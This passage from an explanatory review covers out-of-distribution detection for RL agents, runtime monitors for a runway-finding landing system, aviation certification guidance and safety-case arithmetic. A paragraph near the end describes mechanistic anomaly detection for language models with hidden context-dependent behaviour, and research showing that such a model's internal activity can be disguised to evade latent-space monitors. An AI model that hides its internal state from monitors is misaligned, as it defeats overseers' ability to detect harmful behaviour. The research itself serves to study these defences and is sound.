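Reinforcement learning data have no class labels, so the definitions based on P(Y) don't carry over directly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adapts Yang and colleagues' terms. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the transition function, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives examples for a car: using it at night after training it by day is a sensory anomaly, and a change in its tyres' friction is a semantic anomaly.

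Sensory anomalies match covariate shift fairly well, but for an agent, "semantic" anomalies are changes in the laws of motion. The horse, the standard example of semantic shift for a classifier, changes neither the camera nor the laws of motion, so it fits neither category. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes a distinction that fits the horse better. It separates reaching a state that was rare in training, such as a road with a horse on it, from being deployed where the transition function differs, such as on ice.

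| Change | Classifier's categories | Nasvytis and colleagues | Boult and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse on the road | Semantic shift | No clear place | World and observation novelty |
| A smear on the lens | Covariate shift | Sensory anomaly | Faux novelty |
| Ice that looks like water | No shift in the pictures | Semantic anomaly | World novelty, observable once the car brakes |
| An owner who now wants a smooth ride, not a fast one | No shift in the pictures | No place | A new task, with new dissimilarity and regret functions |

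Snow belongs in more than one row because it changes both the look of the road and its grip. An engineer who treats snow only as covariate shift and trains the classifier to recognize snow-covered cars has not dealt with the change in grip.

Of the older categories, concept shift is the closest to changed dynamics. The same state and action now have a new result, much as the same picture had a new correct label after the council reclassified the scooters. Nobody could detect that relabelling without collecting new labels, but the car observes the result of its own action a moment later. Changed dynamics can therefore be detectable without labels, but only after the agent has acted.

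Neither set of shift categories includes a changed goal. It isn't a novel input in Boult and colleagues' framework either, because the task determines which inputs count as novel.

### Tests with anomalies that are correlated over time

In most experiments on RL detectors, researchers train a policy in a simulator, train a detector on normal runs, and then change something partway through a new run. The detector scores every step, and a good detector gives higher scores after the change.

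Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unrealistic because they added either fresh random noise at every step or a fixed change such as different gravity. Dust on a lens instead causes errors that persist from one reading to the next. They imitate this with an autoregressive process,

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where Y_t is the error at step t, ε_t is fresh noise and φ sets how much of the last error remains. With φ = 0.95, an error of 10 centimetres leaves 9.5 at the next step, plus whatever fresh noise adds. In a second version, each error depends on the one two steps earlier.

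Each policy was trained with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment, the noise became correlated but no stronger, so a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting the presence of noise. In some tests the noise affected only the observations, and in others it disturbed the state and so changed the dynamics.

The paper that introduced DEXTER compared it with PEDM, the leading method at the time, and with two changepoint detectors, which are statistical methods for finding when a data stream changes. PEDM trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and the anomaly score is the error of the closest prediction. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor. It scores them with isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat points that are quickly separated from the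 rest as anomalous.

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests. PEDM averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it disturbed the state, not much better than chance. PEDM did better than DEXTER on older tests with severe changes. When a strong constant force acted in CartPole, PEDM's AUROC was 1.00 and DEXTER's was 0.56. When the force was weak, DEXTER scored 0.72 and PEDM 0.59. A window of readings works better than a single-step predictor for small changes that persist, but the single-step predictor is better for sudden, large changes.

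DEXTER's many statistics may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the window's average and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. In the six tests that disturbed the state in a robot-arm task, its detector averaged an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for DEXTER. It trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that it may be responding to noise in general, without distinguishing between patterns of noise.

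### Tests with changed dynamics

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, found a flaw in the usual way of grading these detectors, which compares scores before and after a change. In their test, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and some scores rise towards the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong. The comparison counts this rise as successful detection. To demonstrate this, they labelled the last two thirds of normal flights as anomalous. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge still achieved an AUROC of 0.81.

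They correct this by comparing each score after the change with the score at the same step of a normal flight that had the same starting conditions. With this comparison, the diverging-trajectories detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The table shows the best of eight detectors for six of their nine changes. Each flight had 334 steps left after the change, and a flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

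| Change | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector's alarm, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movement scaled up | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement scaled up gradually | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM was the best detector for the last four changes, but its alarm rarely went off in time. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to normal data, which prevents most false alarms but also most true ones. For the scaled-up movement, a detector based on windows of readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised its alarm after only 27 steps.

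*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same team, tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. It confirms that single observations can look normal even when the dynamics have changed. When movement was scaled up in the spacecraft task, the Mahalanobis distance, which scores one state at a time, had an AUROC of 0.545, while PEDM reached 0.790. When readings arrived late, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.504, because an old reading still looks normal on its own.

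Their new detector, ACTI, learns to predict each transition both forwards and backwards in time and checks whether the two probabilities differ unusually. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. But a version that only predicts forwards did about as well and raised its alarm slightly sooner, so they recommend that version.

Giving the detector the agent's chosen action raised the AUROC by only 0.010. In a pilot with a single policy and the older grading method, the gain had appeared to be 0.09. The action may add little because these policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state. The gain might be larger for an agent that behaves less predictably.

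The averages are better evidence about faulty sensors than about changed dynamics, because they cover only the four changes that the team could control in every environment. Three of these altered recorded observations, and one caused a control to stick.

The study also tested a simple version of a changed goal, in which only the reward drifted. The transition detectors' scores stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses the reward. The AUROC of a detector that did use it rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift grew. But a car on the road may receive no reward signal, and without one it couldn't use such a detector.

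### Asking for help when a detector fires

A classifier can decline to answer, but, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a robot must always choose an action, even when its monitor reports that a component is unreliable. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to manual control or park itself. Such a fallback needs its own safety check, since a drone that lands whenever it is unsure might land on a busy road.

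The takeover paper describes a way for a person to intervene when a policy is failing, and the interventions also provide new training data. Because errors compound, the person's task is easier if the request for help comes early. But a detector set to trigger early will also trigger often, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can teach operators to ignore the system. They set most of their thresholds so that 5% of normal steps would trigger an alarm. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average.

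Such a threshold also makes short delays less impressive. On average, ACTI's alarm came 11 steps after a change, but an alarm that went off at random in 5% of steps would come after only about 20.

Nasvytis and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding up evidence. Their extended detector, DEXTER+C, keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the current score and Ā is the average score in normal runs. It halts the agent when the total passes a threshold, which they chose so that about 1% of normal runs would trigger it. If normal scores average 0.40 and a fault raises them to 0.45, the total grows by about 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 0.98 after 20 steps. No single score needs to look alarming.

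The drawback is that detection takes longer. In Mittag and colleagues' larger study, DEXTER+C took 132 steps on average. At ten steps a second, a car going 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 180 metres in that time.

An agent also doesn't always need to ask about something unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone, which is much more likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a nearby tree than if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away. In Boult and colleagues' terms, asking is worthwhile when it is likely to reduce regret, so the CartPole agent had no need to ask about gravity.

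The helper must also be able to do better than the agent. A remote operator who sees only the camera image would also be fooled by the ice, but a passenger who feels the car slide might not be. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn to coordinate with experts, treats working with a helper as a separate skill.

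## Which safety question does each formulation answer?

Besides asking a person for help, an operator might respond to an alarm by discarding the input, retraining the model or stopping the system. The right choice depends on the kind of problem the alarm indicates. The same detection score could help a council remove mislabelled pictures from the road camera's training data or make a self-driving car pull over. A false alarm would lose the council one picture, but it could leave the car's passengers stranded on a motorway.

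### Questions, responses and blind spots

| Formulation | Question it answers | Response it supports | Failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Which items in this dataset don't belong, such as planted or mislabelled pictures? | Check them, then relabel or discard them | Planted items that resemble genuine ones, or that resemble each other in large numbers |
| Anomaly detection | Does this item depart from normal, as a defective part does? | Take it off the production line for a person to inspect | A defect that many of the "normal" training items share |
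| Novelty detection | Does this item belong to a class missing from training? | Collect and label similar items, then retrain | A familiar item whose correct label has changed |
| Open-set recognition | Which known class does this object belong to, if any? | Withhold the label or ask a person | A known object with the wrong known label |
| OOD detection | Did this input come from a different distribution? | Switch to a safer method or ask a person | A wrong answer on a familiar input |
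| Dataset shift detection | Have the inputs as a whole drifted since training? | Check for harm, then adapt or retrain | One unfamiliar input among thousands, or new correct labels for the same inputs |
| Model-scope monitoring | Is the model's answer to this input wrong? | Withhold the answer, use a second method or ask a person | A mistake that leaves the model's internal signals looking normal |
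| Monitoring of the operational design domain | Is the system working in the conditions its engineers designed it for? | Hand over control or stop | A fault within those conditions, or a change that no sensor measures |

Data cleaning involves checking labels as well as finding odd pictures. A clear photograph of a car labelled "bicycle" is an ordinary picture, so the detector has to compare it with its label to find the error. Planted items are harder to find if they resemble each other, as the sevens hidden among the zeros did.

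The response to drift depends on what has changed. If only the class proportions have changed, an engineer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Suppose the road camera's software gives a blurred picture a 30% probability of showing a bicycle, and the share of bicycles has since risen from 10% to 40%. The engineer multiplies the 30% by 4 (40/10) and the remaining 70% by two thirds (60/90), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The probability of a bicycle becomes 72%. If the pictures themselves have changed, as they do in snow, this correction isn't enough.

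### Three kinds of monitor

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions that engineers designed a system for. The idea comes from research on automated driving. For the road camera, the domain might be a dry road in daylight, with any kind of traffic.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combine this idea with OOD detection and model scope. They place all three in the space of possible inputs. The in-distribution region lies inside the design domain, because engineers should collect training data to represent that domain. The model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right, overlaps the in-distribution region but doesn't match it. This gives three kinds of threat, each with its own monitor:

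- **A violation of the design domain**, such as a picture taken at night. The monitor checks explicit rules, often with data from other sensors such as a clock or a rain gauge. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify the monitor and regulators can certify it.
- **An OOD input inside the design domain**, such as a horse in daylight. The monitor examines the picture and any accompanying sensor data, but not the model's response to them.
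- **An error on an in-distribution input**, such as the ordinary cyclist whom the software labels "pedestrian". The monitor examines the model's internal features or its output.

Under this scheme, most methods that researchers call OOD detectors are model-scope monitors. The maximum softmax probability, the energy score, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance all rely on the model's features or output. Dario and colleagues argue that an alarm from such a method is ambiguous, because either the input is unusual or the model has made an error on an ordinary one. They therefore agree with Guérin and colleagues that these methods should be graded by how well they detect the model's errors.

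The scheme makes it clearer what each monitor measures, but reclassifying a method doesn't make it perform well in its new category. The Mahalanobis distance becomes a model-scope monitor, yet Jaeger and colleagues found it worse than the plain softmax score at detecting mistakes on ordinary images. A method's category can also depend on which network's features it uses. A distance computed from the road camera's own classifier would be a model-scope monitor, while the same distance computed from a separate network would be an OOD monitor.

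The scheme also leaves fewer tools for finding new classes. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a new class from the input alone is difficult because it requires interpreting the image's content. Their experiment tests only changes in appearance.

### The runway experiment

The experiment concerns a system that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in a camera image. Its design domain has four conditions:

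1. The runway has distinctive markings.
2. The aircraft is in the approach zone of exactly one runway.
3. The whole runway is visible.
4. The landing takes place in clear daylight without bad weather.

Six ranges define the approach zone, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side.

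The images came from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Of its 12,212 synthetic training images, 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the approach zone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest, then used 6,410 images from 22 runways to train a small object detector and 1,458 images from five other runways to validate it. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some from outside the approach zone.

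They arranged the monitors in series:

1. The design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the six ranges.
2. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images.
3. If both monitors accept the image, the model looks for the runway.
4. The model-scope monitor, a version of Outside-the-Box, rejects the answer if the model's internal features fall outside the boxes built from correct detections in training.

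An answer counted as wrong if the model missed the runway, marked something else, or predicted a rectangle whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the area they covered together.

The study grades each monitor with three measures, each a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table, calculated from these three, is the model's error rate on the images the monitor accepts.

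| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

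Together, the three monitors caught about half of the model's errors. But they rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate on the rest was only 2.5 points lower than with no monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two reduced availability by more than ten points without lowering that error rate.

The design-domain and OOD monitors improved safety only slightly more than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. The design-domain monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and produced a safety gain of 4.6%, compared with 4.1% for random rejection. The OOD monitor's gain was 4.1%, compared with 3.9%. The model-scope monitor did much better than random rejection, with a gain of 4.0% compared with 2.1%.

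Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The design-domain monitor can still be useful despite its low gain. The model did almost as well outside the approach zone as inside it, but an airline might still want to reject images from outside the zone because the engineers never designed the system to handle them.

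In a second experiment, they corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, for a total of 15 settings and 33,180 images. The corruption didn't change the aircraft's recorded position and orientation, so the design-domain monitor couldn't detect it. The table shows four of the settings.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | Model-scope monitor: safety gain | Model-scope monitor: availability cost |
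|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor caught every error on noisy images because it rejected almost every noisy image. Rejecting that many makes sense when the noise is severe, but with mild noise the model was still right about 68% of the time. With medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as in the uncorrupted test set, although the model's error rate had nearly doubled.

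The model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors under severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the model's own features, which the noise also disrupts. They therefore recommend removing clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-scope monitor for the rest.

The fog result also shows that the categories depend on the available sensors. Fog violates the fourth condition of the design domain, so the first monitor should reject foggy images. But it had no weather data, and the OOD monitor rejected them instead. With a visibility sensor, the same images would count as violations of the design domain.

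Dario and colleagues concede that their monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. The consequences of a false rejection depend on how the system responds, which the experiment doesn't model. Ignoring one frame and waiting for the next has little effect, while abandoning a landing uses fuel and time and adds to the crew's workload.

### What aviation guidance requires

In Europe, the rules for such a system would come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out what it expects of systems that assist people or work with them in a team. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for certification.

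*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) identifies three targets in the guidance for monitoring during operation: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation", the internal picture of its surroundings that it uses to reach an answer. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarizes the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions and a check that they match the training distribution. These two tasks correspond to monitoring the design domain and detecting OOD inputs, respectively.

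EASA's paper also covers recording data for use after a flight. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. The data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and let analysts follow trends over longer periods. Analysts can use the data to check whether the inputs have drifted from the assumptions behind the design domain, which is a form of dataset shift detection. Investigators also need the data to reconstruct what happened before an accident.

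Before deployment, companies also have to prove that their data cover the whole design domain without critical gaps, according to the reading of the guidelines in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). That is difficult even for the runway system. If engineers divide each of the six approach ranges into ten intervals, they get a million combinations. The 6,410 training images could cover at most 0.6% of them, so the engineers would need coarser intervals, far more images, or an argument that the model behaves predictably between the examples.

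*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the data and the network. The runway dataset illustrates this problem, since more than a third of its training images fell outside the domain that Dario and colleagues specified.

EASA is still preparing formal rules. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, as reported in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA hopes the framework will later cover more areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions a second proposal planned for 2026.

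### Monitoring a network's internal representation

Valentin and colleagues think monitoring of the situation representation is the least developed of the three targets. They propose a monitor for a network that finds the four corners of a runway. Its purpose is to check whether the network has found the features it needs before anyone relies on its answer. The method has five steps:

1. The network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each one as a list of 384 numbers.
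2. An algorithm learns 512 recurring patterns in these lists, called atoms, and approximates each list as a combination of eight atoms.
3. The researchers sort the atoms into content and style. The images come from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. An atom that appears about equally often in all four counts as content, because it probably reflects the runway itself. One that appears mainly in some sources counts as style.
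4. They check how much the network's answer depends on each group.
5. They train a simple classifier to decide from the active atoms whether the image contains what the network needs.

The classifier rejects an image by default, and each atom it uses can only make acceptance more likely. Suppose its score starts at −3 and each active atom adds 1. With one active atom, the score is −2, which converts to a 12% probability that the image is usable. With five, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%.

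Valentin and colleagues found that content atoms accounted for 82% of the network's reliance. A second network, which had no pretraining, had almost the same share (80%) but a larger average error (7.4 pixels instead of 4.4), so a high share doesn't show that a network is accurate. The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 atoms to reach an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those were content atoms.

The test was easier than the monitor's intended task. The unusable images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the classifier was trained on other crops of the same kind. It therefore learned to recognize whether a runway was present. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so many of its predictions were near or beyond that limit. The test doesn't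 show whether the monitor would detect them.

The division into content and style depends on which sources are chosen. If all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as content. The terms also differ from those of Dario and colleagues. Valentin and colleagues define "out-of-model-scope" by missing internal features, while Guérin and colleagues define it by wrong answers. They also treat OOD detection as a check on the model's output, which Dario and colleagues exclude from OOD monitoring.

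Mechanistic anomaly detection is a related idea from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described it in 2022. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and reports that the diamond is on camera. In training, it gave this report because the diamond was there. If it later gives the same report because someone has put a photograph in front of the camera, a detector would flag the output because the internal process that produced it is different, even though the output looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a variety of detectors on language models trained to answer differently in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space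 Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers can make a model's internal activity look normal while it behaves harmfully.

### Why a detection score is not a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A high AUROC could be part of that evidence, but the argument also has to show how often the whole system will fail.

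Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how runtime detection can enter such an argument. Their example is a car that has to recognize stop signs on public streets in Germany. When there is a stop sign, the probability that the software misses it without a warning must be no more than 0.2%. They bound that probability by

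t(1 − s − d) + s(1 − r),

where t is the failure rate established by testing, s is the probability that the car is outside its intended scope, d is the share of failures that a monitor catches within that scope, and r is the share of out-of-scope uses that a monitor catches. The calculation assumes the worst, that the software always fails outside its scope. The table shows how each kind of evidence changes the failure rate that the tests may allow.

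| Evidence added | Highest acceptable t |
|---|---|
| Testing only, with no use outside the scope | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% probability of use outside the scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of failures within the scope | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |

In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, and the 30% is a deliberately cautious lower bound that allows for chance. The GPS figure assumes that half of the out-of-scope uses occur abroad and that GPS catches 99% of those.

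Kläs and colleagues don't think a learned OOD detector can supply a value for r. Engineers can measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary images, but they have no representative sample of everything outside the scope. A detector that catches 95% of one set of unfamiliar images may catch a much smaller share of those a car encounters on the road. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence, but question whether a quantitative argument should rely on them.

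A safety case also needs a fixed threshold, which AUROC doesn't supply. Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds for 24 monitors, testing each against nine threats that included new classes, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the same threat as the test. That helps little with unforeseen threats, and engineers who had such examples would probably train the model on them. Adding a mixture of other threats to the tuning data didn't solve the problem, because it spread out the scores for both right and wrong answers too much.

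For unknown threats, they advise tuning on ordinary data alone and maximizing the g-mean, the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of mistakes the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct answers it accepts. A monitor that rejects 60% of mistakes and accepts 90% of correct answers has a g-mean of 0.73. One that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, so maximizing the g-mean avoids the reject-everything thresholds that the F1 score sometimes produced.

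When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is much more accurate than the one in the example of horses on the road. Suppose one runway image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, and a detector catches 99% of obstacles with a 1% false-alarm rate. If its scores for images with and without obstacles follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.9995. In a million images, it catches 99 of the 100 with obstacles but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

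Proving that the detector catches 99% of obstacles is also hard. Even if it never missed one, engineers would need 299 independent examples to show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence. At one obstacle per 10,000 images, they would have to collect about three million images, and more if some were consecutive frames of the same obstacle, which aren't independent. Staged or simulated obstacles are easier to obtain, but then the engineers have to argue that they resemble real ones.

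These calculations assume that nobody chooses the inputs to defeat the detector. AUROC measures performance on randomly drawn images, but an attacker looks for images the detector misses. Jaziri and colleagues point out that an adversarial image can look nearly identical to a normal one and still produce very different activity inside the network. Adding a few black pixels can instead change the image visibly while hardly affecting that activity. An attacker who knows whether a detector measures the image or the network's activity can choose a change it is likely to miss. The runway experiment's OOD monitor, for example, measures only brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, which a subtle adversarial change would barely affect.

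An attacker can also keep trying. If a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar images and its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is 99.3%. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can make those attempts on the copy, without triggering an alarm on the real system.
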